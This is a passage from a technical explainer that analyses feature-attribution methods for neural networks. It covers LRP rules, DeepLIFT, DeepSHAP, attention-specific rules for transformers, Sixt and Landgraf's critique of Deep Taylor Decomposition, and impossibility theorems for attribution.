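A non-zero ε changes the ratio for an active neuron from 1 to $z_k / (z_k + \varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a neuron whose sum is 2 passes back 80 per cent of its relevance, while one whose sum is 0.1 passes back only 17 per cent. The rule therefore loses relevance at every layer and reduces it most for weakly active neurons. It also makes the attributions depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights has no effect on LRP-0, but under the ε rule the neuron loses a smaller share of its relevance. Ancona and colleagues and Deng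 and colleagues treat ε as negligible when they equate the ε rule with gradient × input.

The equivalence also fails for other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP replaces the slope of each non-linearity with the ratio of its output to its input. For softplus at 0.1, this ratio is 7.4 while the slope is 0.52. The ratio grows without limit as the input approaches zero, because softplus is 0.69 there. Ancona and colleagues also found that the ε rule failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks with softplus or sigmoid activations. So replacing ReLU with softplus is helpful for studying Integrated Gradients but can be misleading for LRP.

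### Two networks with the same outputs

For non-negative inputs, the following two networks both compute $x_1 + x_2$:

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad G = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1).$$

At $(1, 1)$, $F$ and $G$ both output 2. The z⁺ rule splits the relevance of $F$ equally between the inputs, giving $(1, 1)$. In $G$, the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the second has a negative output weight, so the rule assigns all the relevance to the first hidden neuron. It then divides that relevance between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, giving $(4/3, 2/3)$.

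| Rule | Attributions on $F$ | Attributions on $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| ε, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $(0.80, 0.80)$ | $(0.84, 0.69)$ |
| γ, with $\gamma = 1$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1.2, 0.8)$ |
| αβ, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(2/3, 4/3)$ |
| z⁺ | $(1, 1)$ | $(4/3, 2/3)$ |

The αβ row uses the exception for neurons without negative contributions. The αβ and z⁺ rules rank the two features of $G$ in opposite orders, even though $G$ is symmetric in them.

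Implementation invariance does not strictly apply to $F$ and $G$, because they differ for some negative inputs. At $(-1, 2)$, for example, $F$ is 1 and $G$ is 0. Replacing each $x_i$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ in both networks makes them equal everywhere. Each new neuron has one input and passes all its relevance to it, so the attributions under the z⁺ rule stay the same. The z⁺ rule therefore violates implementation invariance on the modified networks.

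The z⁺ rule can violate the dummy axiom in the same way. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ does not depend on $x_1$. At $(1, 1)$, its three hidden neurons contribute 1, $-1$ and 1 to the output. The z⁺ rule ignores the negative contribution and gives each of the other two neurons half the relevance, so $x_1$ gets 0.5.

| Rule | Conserves relevance if there are no biases | Biases | Implementation invariant |
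|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Yes | Absorb a share | Yes, on ReLU networks |
| ε | No, some is lost at each neuron | Absorb a share | Only approximately, for small ε |
| γ | Yes | Absorb a share, with positive biases boosted | No |
| αβ | Yes, with the exception above | Left out | No |
| z⁺ | Yes | Left out | No |

### Allocation verdicts, one layer at a time

Deng and colleagues also judged the propagation methods by their three principles.

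| Method | Low approximation error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP-αβ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deep Taylor (z⁺) | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deng and colleagues treat LRP-ε and gradient × input as one method, so they give both the same verdicts. The verdicts on LRP-ε are therefore open to the same doubt, because with the expansion at the baseline, it meets the requirement of low approximation error but not that of complete allocation.

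LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor fail the second principle because they give features with positive contributions part of the effects of features with negative ones. For example, a linear neuron $x_1 - x_2$ at $(3, 1)$ has independent effects of 3 and $-1$ and no interaction. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give $(3, -1)$. The z⁺ rule gives $(2, 0)$, so it includes the effect of $x_2$ in $x_1$'s attribution. The criticism seems right, since a linear function leaves little room for disagreement.

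The favourable verdicts on the DeepLIFT rules and DeepSHAP are less informative, because the theorem on LRP-ε covers the whole network, while those on the other five methods treat a single neuron as the output and the neurons in the layer below as the features. A neuron depends only on a weighted sum of its inputs, so at this scale the Rescale rule matches Integrated Gradients and divides each Taylor term in proportion to the exponents. DeepSHAP applies the Shapley value at each neuron, so it divides each term equally among the inputs involved. RevealCancel splits an interaction between positive and negative inputs equally between the two groups.

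These results do not carry over to the whole network. Two networks that compute the same function can have different hidden neurons, so a rule may divide the effects correctly at every neuron and still give the inputs different attributions in the two networks. The Rescale rule and DeepSHAP both satisfy all three principles in the table, but the Rescale rule gives different attributions for $f$ and $g$, and DeepSHAP's attributions for $x_1 x_2 x_3$ depend on which two features the network multiplies first.

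The experiments do not fill this gap. Deng and colleagues left all six propagation methods out of their fitting test because the derived formulas mainly describe the step from one layer to the next.

### Continuity as a defence of LRP

Defenders of LRP compare methods on continuity as well as on conservation and implementation invariance. Continuity means that nearly identical inputs with nearly identical predictions should get nearly identical attributions. One can measure a method's worst violation by

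$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert A(x) - A(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2},$$

the largest change in the attributions per unit of change in the input.

Gradient × input does badly on this measure. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, it gives $(1.01, 0)$ at $(1.01, 1)$ and $(0, 1.01)$ at $(1, 1.01)$. The inputs are only 0.014 apart and the output is 1.01 at both, but all the credit moves from one feature to the other. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs get closer together. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline jumps in the same way, because the feature that is larger at the input is also larger along the whole path from the baseline.

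For non-negative inputs, a ReLU network can compute the maximum as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)\bigr].$$

On this network the z⁺ rule gives $(0.51, 0.50)$ at $(1.01, 1)$ and $(0.50, 0.51)$ at $(1, 1.01)$, so the jump is gone. The rules differ in how they treat a neuron that is about to switch off. At $(1.01, 1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has an activation of only 0.01 and, because of the factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, a relevance of 0.005. LRP-0 passes back 0.505 to $x_1$ and $-0.5$ to $x_2$ from this neuron, but nothing once $x_1$ falls below $x_2$. The z⁺ rule passes back 0.005 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, and the 0.005 shrinks smoothly to zero as the neuron switches off. The γ rule smooths the attributions similarly, and Samek and colleagues compare it to averaging the gradient over many slightly altered inputs.

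They argue that deep networks need such smoothing. In the worst case, the number of jumps in the gradient grows exponentially with the depth of a ReLU network. When they fed an image classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score.

However, a method can be both continuous and implementation invariant. The Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs, so it is invariant, and it is continuous whenever the model is. On the network above, it gives the same attributions as the z⁺ rule. If the network instead computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, only the z⁺ attributions change. They are still continuous, but at $(1, 1)$ they are $(0, 1)$, even though the two features are interchangeable and equal.

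LRP's main advantage over the Shapley value is speed, since it needs only one backward pass. Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP explanations per second on the image classifier VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for a version of Integrated Gradients that used 25 evaluations per image and 2.4 for occlusion with patches. To test faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and filled the gaps by inpainting. Removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowered the score fastest at the start, but the decline then stalled. In one example, removing 10 per cent of the pixels destroyed most of the score for a dog, although the picture looked almost intact. Following LRP's order removed the evidence more steadily. For large images, a continuous but implementation-dependent method may well be a reasonable compromise.

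### Attention and normalization

Transformers contain two kinds of layer that the five rules do not cover. An attention layer represents each token (a word, part of a word or image patch) by a weighted average of vectors called values, $O = AV$. The attention weights are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where the matrices $Q$ and $K$, called queries and keys, also come from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of each query and key vector. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A normalization layer rescales each token's vector, usually by dividing it by its standard deviation.

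*Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that conservation breaks because the attention weights and the normalization statistics depend on the input. For the simplified normalization $y = x_1 / \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, the output at $(3, 4)$ is 0.6, but gradient × input gives $(0.384, -0.384)$, which adds up to zero. The total is zero for every input, because multiplying both features by the same positive number leaves $y$ unchanged. For a product of two features, the total is instead twice the output.

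*XAI for Transformers* dealt with both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, a method later papers call CP-LRP. In the example, the denominator becomes a constant 5, and the attributions are $(0.6, 0)$. They now add up to the output, but $x_2$ gets nothing, even though setting it to zero would raise $y$ to 1. Likewise, CP-LRP sends all the relevance of an attention layer to the values and none to the queries and keys. A token whose only role is to direct attention to another token therefore gets no relevance.

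*AttnLRP* gives half of the relevance of a product to each factor, so relevance also reaches the attention weights. It must then pass through the softmax, for which the rule is

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Bigl(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_{i'} R_{A_{i'}}\Bigr),$$

where $Z_i$ is a score before the softmax and $A_i$ the resulting weight. This is gradient × input applied to the softmax alone. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write that the rules of *AttnLRP* conserve relevance locally, but this is not true of the softmax rule. If all the scores are zero, the rule passes back zero, however much relevance arrives. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, acknowledge the loss and defend it by comparing the softmax to a bias: it has a non-zero output even when its inputs are zero.

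Neither version conserves relevance exactly in an ordinary transformer, because the biases of the linear layers absorb some of it. Arras and colleagues suggest checking the software by setting all biases to zero, since the attributions should then add up to the output. Some transformers add a vector for each token's position to the token's own vector. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that adding up only the tokens' relevance in these models also violates conservation. It proposes propagating relevance to the positions as well and including it in the final map.

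Developers can implement these rules without writing a separate backward pass. *RelP* (2025) gives the attention rule as $y_j = \sum_i x_i\,[A_{ij}]_{\text{const.}}$, so the software computes the attention weights as usual but treats them as constants when it takes derivatives. Ordinary gradient × input on the altered model then gives the LRP attributions. Arras and colleagues extend this method to *AttnLRP*, and their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software on the two models they timed. CP-LRP therefore conserves the output of a model whose attention weights stay fixed when the tokens change. That model matches the real one at the input being explained but can differ from it at any other input.

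Splitting products in half also violates implementation invariance. You et al. show this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. The attributions are $(6, 6, 12)$ if the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, but $(12, 6, 6)$ if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Each split is the Shapley value for a single product, so the violation appears only when one product feeds into another.

They also trained simple attention networks without a softmax on small images of digits. These networks can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, and the choice changed the attributions. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. The result is a valid counterexample to the axiom, but it does not show how much LRP varies between realistic implementations of the same transformer.

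### Comparisons on language and vision models

The evidence on whether CP-LRP or *AttnLRP* works better is mixed. You et al. compared both with occlusion on the language model BERT, using film reviews. CP-LRP agreed with occlusion better, mainly because it skips the softmax in the middle and late layers. In earlier layers, the product rule of *AttnLRP* could be more helpful. They also note that *AttnLRP* does better on tests that insert or delete the top-ranked tokens. Occlusion is a questionable standard for a conserving method, since it counts interactions several times. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, it gives 24 to every feature.

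Arras and colleagues used grammar to get closer to a right answer. Their models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a good attribution should point to the verb's subject. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject is among the two highest-ranked tokens. ALTI-Logit is another method that decomposes the output with the attention weights held fixed. The method labeled "gradient" uses only the gradient's size.

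| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| ALTI-Logit | | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random ranking | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

Both versions of LRP clearly beat gradient × input, which was no better than a random ranking on GPT-2, so the special rules for transformers make a difference. But the order of the better methods changes from model to model, and Arras and colleagues cannot explain why. The test also assumes that the model relies on the subject, but a model could get the verb right by using another noun with the same number. All three models are small by current standards.

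Some image transformers restrict attention to small windows or merge neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper, and the existing rules do not cover these changes. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended *AttnLRP* to such models in the obvious way, using plain gradients wherever a rule was missing. On five of them, the relevance either collapsed to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The maps still located the objects well, because a map can have a highest point even when its values add up to zero.

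Nishankar and colleagues classify each operation as a linear map, a product of two input-dependent quantities, a normalization or gate, or a rearrangement, and apply one conserving rule to each kind. They prove that chaining these rules conserves relevance. The method does not yet cover some models, such as MobileViT, whose normalization layers work differently. On EfficientViT, its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for competing methods. This is weak evidence of quality, because they also found that a fixed blob in the centre of the picture does extremely well on datasets of large, centred objects.

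Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for 47 basic operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications. These covered 99.92 per cent of the operations in 15 varied architectures, and the attributions were about as faithful as those from specialised software on the image models they tested. Rules at this level can make the attributions depend on small details of the code, such as the order of additions. For an addition $a + b$, they suggest dividing relevance in proportion to $|a|$ and $|b|$. If a program sums 3, $-1$ and 1, the three numbers then get attributions of $(1.5, 0.5, 1)$ if it adds the first two first, and $(3, 0, 0)$ if it adds the last two first.

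## Deep Taylor Decomposition: whether Taylor's theorem justifies the rules

Bach and colleagues chose most of LRP's rules by trial and judgment. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues tried to derive such rules from Taylor's theorem. Their method appeared in a journal in 2017, and many later papers cite it as the theoretical foundation of LRP. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022), Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theorem doesn't support the rules.

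### One expansion for each neuron

Suppose there is an input $\tilde x$, close to $x$, for which the output is zero. Montavon and colleagues call it a root point, and give the example of a street photograph with the building blurred out. The first-order Taylor expansion around $\tilde x$ is

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i),$$

and each term can serve as the attribution to one feature. But finding the nearest root of a large network is slow and may fail, and the higher-order terms that the formula drops can be large.

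Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It begins with the output neuron, whose relevance is the prediction. It then treats the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron as a function of the activations $a_j$ in the layer below, and expands this function around a root point $\tilde a^{(k)}$ where the relevance is zero. Neuron $j$ collects the terms that involve its own activation:

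$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}\bigl(\tilde a^{(k)}\bigr)\,\bigl(a_j - \tilde a_j^{(k)}\bigr).$$

The same step, repeated down to the input layer, gives the attributions. Every neuron $k$ has its own root point.

Montavon and colleagues require an attribution to be conservative, meaning that its values always sum to $f(x)$, and positive, meaning that none of them is ever negative. They call an attribution consistent if it is both. The first requirement is the same as conservation, so it is equivalent to completeness when $f(b) = 0$. Positivity is much stronger than non-decreasing positivity, because it forbids negative attributions even when a feature lowers the output. They acknowledge that requiring positivity amounts to assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence.

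Consistency constrains attributions only slightly more than completeness does, since giving the whole output to the first pixel is consistent. Montavon and colleagues expect the algorithm to supply whatever else a meaningful attribution needs, so whether the attribution is meaningful depends mostly on the choice of root points.

### Deriving the w² and z⁺ rules

Consider one neuron whose relevance equals its activation, $R = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_i w_i x_i + c)$, with a bias $c$ that is zero or negative. If the neuron is on, we can look for a root point by moving from $x$ in some direction $v$, so that $\tilde x = x - t v$. The neuron's sum reaches zero when $t = R / \sum_i w_i v_i$. The slope with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$, so feature $i$ receives

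$$w_i\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'} v_{i'}}\,R .$$

The shares add up to 1 for every direction. Choosing $v_i = w_i$ leads to the nearest root point and gives the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

The nearest root point may have negative coordinates, which is impossible if the inputs are ReLU activations. For such layers, Montavon and colleagues lower only the features with positive weights, by setting $v_i = x_i$ if $w_i > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. Lowering these features to zero would leave only negative contributions and the bias, so there must be a root on the way. The shares are then proportional to $x_i w_i^+$, which is the z⁺ rule.

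The example is the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, where it outputs 2. The table also includes the z^B rule, which Montavon and colleagues designed for pixels whose values lie in a fixed range, here from $-1$ to 3. The rows for LRP-0 and the γ rule use versions without the bias.

| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root point | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | $(2, -1)$ | $(1.2, 1.4)$ | $(1.6, 0.4)$ |
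| z⁺ | $(2, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| z^B | $(3, -2)$ | $(1.25, 1.5)$ | $(1.5, 0.5)$ |
| LRP-0 | $(2, 1)$ | $(0.67, 0.33)$ | $(2.67, -0.67)$ |
| γ, with $\gamma = 1$ | $(4, 1)$ | $(0.86, 0.71)$ | $(2.29, -0.29)$ |

The w² rule gives $x_2$ a positive attribution despite its negative weight, because $x_2$ falls from 1.4 at the root point to 1 at the input, which raises the output.

For a single neuron, the theorem holds exactly in all five rows, since the neuron is linear between the root point and the input. But it gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Even if we require non-negative root points and positive attributions, every split from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ is possible. The split $(0, 2)$ comes from the root point $(2, 3)$.

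Choosing the nearest root selects a single root, but which one depends on the units of the features. If the first feature is recorded in units a tenth as large, its value becomes 20 and its weight 0.2, and its attribution under the w² rule falls from 1.6 to 0.08. The w² rule therefore violates affine scale invariance.

### The step to deep networks

In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. If the z⁺ rule has already dealt with the layer above, neuron $j$ has relevance

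$$R_j = a_j \cdot \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+ R_k}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} .$$

Montavon and colleagues argue that the sum after $a_j$ depends only weakly on the activations, and treat it as a positive constant $d_j$. The relevance is then $d_j$ times a ReLU neuron, which has the same root points as the neuron, and $d_j$ cancels in the shares. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use this assumption to extend the one-neuron rules to networks of any depth.

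(The 2015 paper also offers an alternative, which is to train a small model to predict each neuron's relevance and then decompose that model. This conserves relevance only as well as the small model fits, and the heatmaps for handwritten digits were of similar quality.)

The approximation can fail, as it does in the network used earlier to test implementation invariance, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. At $(3, 1)$ the network outputs 1, and the z⁺ rule assigns all of this to the first hidden neuron, whose activation $a_1$ is 3. The constant is therefore $1/3$, and the approximate relevance, $a_1/3$, reaches zero only at $a_1 = 0$. But the neuron's actual relevance is the network's output, which is already zero at $a_1 = 2$ with $x_2$ fixed at 1. The supposed constant therefore drops from $1/3$ to 0 between $a_1 = 3$ and $a_1 = 2$.

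Sixt and Landgraf object that no such constant can hold for all inputs, because a different input can produce a totally different output. They accept that one could hold locally, as long as the root point stays in a region where the network is linear.

### Root points must share the input's linear region

A ReLU network is linear only within each of its regions, so a first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same region. In other regions the slopes may be quite different, and nothing limits the error.

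In the example, the z⁺ rule puts the root point for the first hidden neuron at $x_1 = 0$. The gradient of $f$ is $(1, -1)$ at the input $(3, 1)$ but $(0, 0)$ at $(0, 1)$. An expansion of $f$ around $(0, 1)$ therefore does not recover the output of 1, and neither did the expansion around the baseline.

Montavon and colleagues restrict biases to zero or negative values so that the origin is always a root point. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the origin can still be unusable. The network $f$ satisfies the restriction, but its gradient at the origin is zero, so the origin isn't in the same region as any input with a useful explanation.

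Sixt and Landgraf prove that going layer by layer does not relax the condition, even though each step involves a simpler function. At any layer, the region of valid root points is never larger than the linear region of the rest of the network, from that layer up to the output. A deep network can have exponentially many linear regions, which leaves very little room around the input for valid root points.

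Sometimes the region contains no root. For $x \ge 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ equals the function in the saturation example. At $x = 2$, the region is everything above 1, and the output is 1 throughout. The z⁺ rule still gives $x$ an attribution of 1, as a conserving method should. The attribution is right even though the derivation fails, so the objection undermines the argument for the rules but not necessarily every map they produce.

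To find out how often the condition fails, Sixt and Landgraf built an untrained network with three layers, ten inputs, ten neurons in each hidden layer, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and computed the root points explicitly for LRP-0, the γ rule, the w² rule and the z⁺ rule. They then compared the gradients at the root points with those at the inputs. The theory requires these gradients always to be equal. For the γ rule with $\gamma = 1$, they were equal for 38.70 per cent of the root points, and none of the four rules reached 100 per cent.

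The true share of valid root points may be even lower, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. For $\gamma = 1$, 13.85 per cent of the root points also produced exactly the same output as the input. Those points can't explain the output, since it doesn't change between the root point and the input.

The experiment was meant to refute a claim that the rules always pick valid root points, and a single random network is enough for that. It is weaker evidence of how often the rules fail in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf reasonably expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions, but the experiment did not test this.

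### Constant root points lead back to the gradient

Sixt and Landgraf show that even when the root points lie in the right region, the result depends on whether those points change with the input.

If they stay fixed under small changes in the input, the relevance of each neuron is a fixed slope multiplied by the distance between its activation and the root point. The slope of this relevance is the same fixed slope. Going down one layer multiplies it by the slopes of that layer, exactly as in the chain rule, so at the input layer

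$$A_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

With a root point of zero this is gradient × input, so the result generalises the equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient × input.

Fixed root points are a natural choice because they require only one search in each linear region. However, they reintroduce the noisy gradients of deep networks, which the method was developed partly to avoid.

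### Moving root points can justify almost anything

If the root points depend on the input, their derivatives with respect to the input enter the calculation. The theory does not constrain these derivatives, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can use them to justify any explanation.

For example, let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $f = h_1 + h_2$, with input $(3, 1)$. If the root point for the output is always $(0, 0)$, the hidden neurons have relevance 3 and 1, and the attributions are $(3, 1)$, as expected.

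Now let the root point be $(h_1 - 3h_2,\; 3h_2 - h_1)$. Its coordinates always sum to zero, so it is always a root of $h_1 + h_2$, and at this input it is still $(0, 0)$. The hidden neurons therefore still have relevance 3 and 1. But as functions of the activations, these are now

$$R_1 = h_1 - (h_1 - 3h_2) = 3h_2, \qquad R_2 = h_2 - (3h_2 - h_1) = h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

The next expansion passes all of $R_1$ to $x_2$, although the first hidden neuron has no connection to $x_2$. Expanding $R_2$ around $(2, 1)$ passes all of it to $x_1$. The attributions are $(1, 3)$, the reverse of the sensible answer, yet they are conservative and positive.

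This trick violates a recommendation, since for inputs close to $(3, 1)$ one coordinate of the root point becomes negative, which a ReLU activation can't be. Developers also don't choose root points this way; they pick a rule such as z⁺, which gives one definite answer for a given network. The result still matters when someone defends a heatmap by citing the theory, because it shows how little the theory rules out.

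Axioms could in principle narrow the choice, but Sixt and Landgraf note that Deep Taylor Decomposition has no counterpart to Shapley's uniqueness theorem. The original argument for going layer by layer is an analogy with divide-and-conquer algorithms. The recommended rules have also changed without any change in the theory. The 2015 paper recommends the z⁺ rule for every layer except the first, while later work by LRP's developers mixes LRP-0, the ε rule and the γ rule, and bases the final choice on what the user finds understandable.

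### One expansion of the whole function

Deng and colleagues also use Taylor's theorem, but they expand the whole function once, around a single baseline, and keep the higher-order terms, so all their effects describe the same change, from that baseline to the input. Deep Taylor Decomposition keeps only first-order terms and uses a different root point for every neuron, so its attributions generally don't explain $f(x) - f(b)$ for any single input $b$. The attributions also depend on how the network is built, which is why the z⁺ rule can violate implementation invariance.

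Montavon and colleagues compared their method with a first-order Taylor expansion of the whole function. They trained a network with 400 hidden neurons on pairs of handwritten digits, to output 100 if either digit was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The expansion, taken at approximately the nearest root, lost a large part of the relevance. Deep Taylor Decomposition conserved all of it and gave no negative values. However, its rules guarantee both properties for any network of this kind, so the comparison checks the software but gives little evidence that the relevance went to the right pixels.

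Replacing ReLU with softplus, the usual remedy when expanding the whole function, helps less here. Each layer's expansion contains a derivative of the relevance in the layer above, and that relevance already contains derivatives. Sixt and Landgraf show that a network with $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$, and nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

### Why later layers lose their influence

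The positivity requirement causes another problem. *When Explanations Lie* describes each application of the z⁺ rule as multiplication by a matrix whose non-negative entries are the shares of relevance that each neuron passes to each neuron below. Multiplying many such matrices makes the columns of the product converge to the same direction.

For example, suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix of shares,

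$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Relevance that starts entirely on the first neuron, $(1, 0)$, becomes $(0.6, 0.4)$ after one layer, $(0.52, 0.48)$ after two and $(0.504, 0.496)$ after three. Relevance that starts entirely on the second neuron becomes $(0.496, 0.504)$ after three layers. If the two starting vectors stand for different classes, the explanations for those classes are then almost identical.

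If the columns have fully aligned, the later layers can change only the map's size or sign, and rescaling the map for display removes any change in size. Yet these layers determine which class the network predicts. Negative shares can prevent this alignment. For example, with 1.5 on the diagonal and $-0.5$ elsewhere, the columns still add up to 1, but the gap between the two neurons' relevance doubles at every layer.

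The proof excludes some cases, such as columns at right angles. Convergence is also slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood. But the w² and z^B rules also have non-negative shares, so the same theorem applies to them. In effect, requiring non-negative relevance, which Montavon and colleagues introduced as a mark of quality, makes the attributions lose information about the output they are meant to explain.

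*When Explanations Lie* tested this on 200 images with a small network and two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were nearly indistinguishable. The paper also replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random vectors and measured how closely the resulting maps aligned. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the maps converged for all the modified backpropagation methods except DeepLIFT.

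The αβ rule converged at its usual setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, even though it has negative shares. Much larger values prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. DeepLIFT does not converge because positive and negative relevance influence each other as they are propagated back towards the input, and a version without this mixing did converge. Gradient × input, and therefore LRP-0, does not converge.

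### The dispute over a visual question test

Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek published apparent counter-evidence in 2022. They used CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple objects, in which the location of the relevant object is known. The z⁺ rule was particularly good at highlighting that object. They suggested that the loss of influence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

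Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with their own network, which answered 93.47 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3 per cent in the earlier work. They produced 1,000 maps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same type (such as "sphere" for "cube"), and for a different question about the same picture. The maps did not visibly change when the wrong answer replaced the correct one, but they highlighted other objects when the question changed.

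They trace this to the architecture. The network divides the picture into an 8 by 8 grid, forms all pairs of grid cells, and attaches a representation of the question to each pair, so the question enters before the final layers. Grid cells that match the question produce stronger activations, and the z⁺ rule distributes relevance according to these activations, whichever answer is being explained.

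Both findings can be true, since a map can mark the right object without depending on the answer. We should also expect some similarity between the maps for "cube" and "sphere", because the same object determines both answers. But if a developer retrained the final layers to output "sphere" whenever they now output "cube", the map would look the same, so it can't explain the answer. The benchmark measured whether the maps marked the right object, and on this network the z⁺ rule could do that with almost no information from the last layers.

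LRP's developers have a partial remedy. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) apply the z⁺ rule only to the convolutional layers and LRP-0 to the fully connected layers above them, and their maps change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf object that the later convolutional layers still have little influence. If the last of these layers has an 8 by 8 grid, LRP-0 can make each of the 64 areas of the map brighter or darker, but the fine pattern inside each area stays the same. The map can therefore show which of two animals in different parts of a photograph supports a prediction, but it is much less useful for telling which details of a single animal made the network choose one breed over another.

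## What the axioms do not guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution does not imply that a slightly higher feature value would raise the model's output, even when the method satisfies every axiom. For example, suppose a bank's model turns down a loan and such a method gives the applicant's income a positive attribution. The applicant cannot conclude from this that a slightly higher income would raise the score.

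### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity. This weak form applies only to models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, and requires feature $i$ to get the same attribution as it would if $f_i$ were the whole model. By completeness, this attribution is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$. Any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and ordinary linearity meets both conditions, so the theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. It also covers versions of these methods that average over many baselines, but not the Shapley value based on conditional expectations.

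A user may want to know how a model's output responds locally, when one feature changes by at most $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. In recourse, the user asks whether to raise or lower the feature to get a better result. When looking for spurious features, the user asks whether the output responds at all to something like a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour the user wants to test inside this interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not. Second, the baseline must lie outside the interval, as a black image usually does.

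"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. The user must decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", from the attribution alone. Let $p_0$ be the user's lowest probability of being right over all the models for which the first hypothesis is true, and $p_1$ the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1 .$$

A coin toss achieves $0.5 + 0.5$, and always answering "rises" achieves $1 + 0$. So no way of reading the attributions has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring them. This does not mean users will be wrong half the time on the models people actually train.

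### Three models with the same attribution

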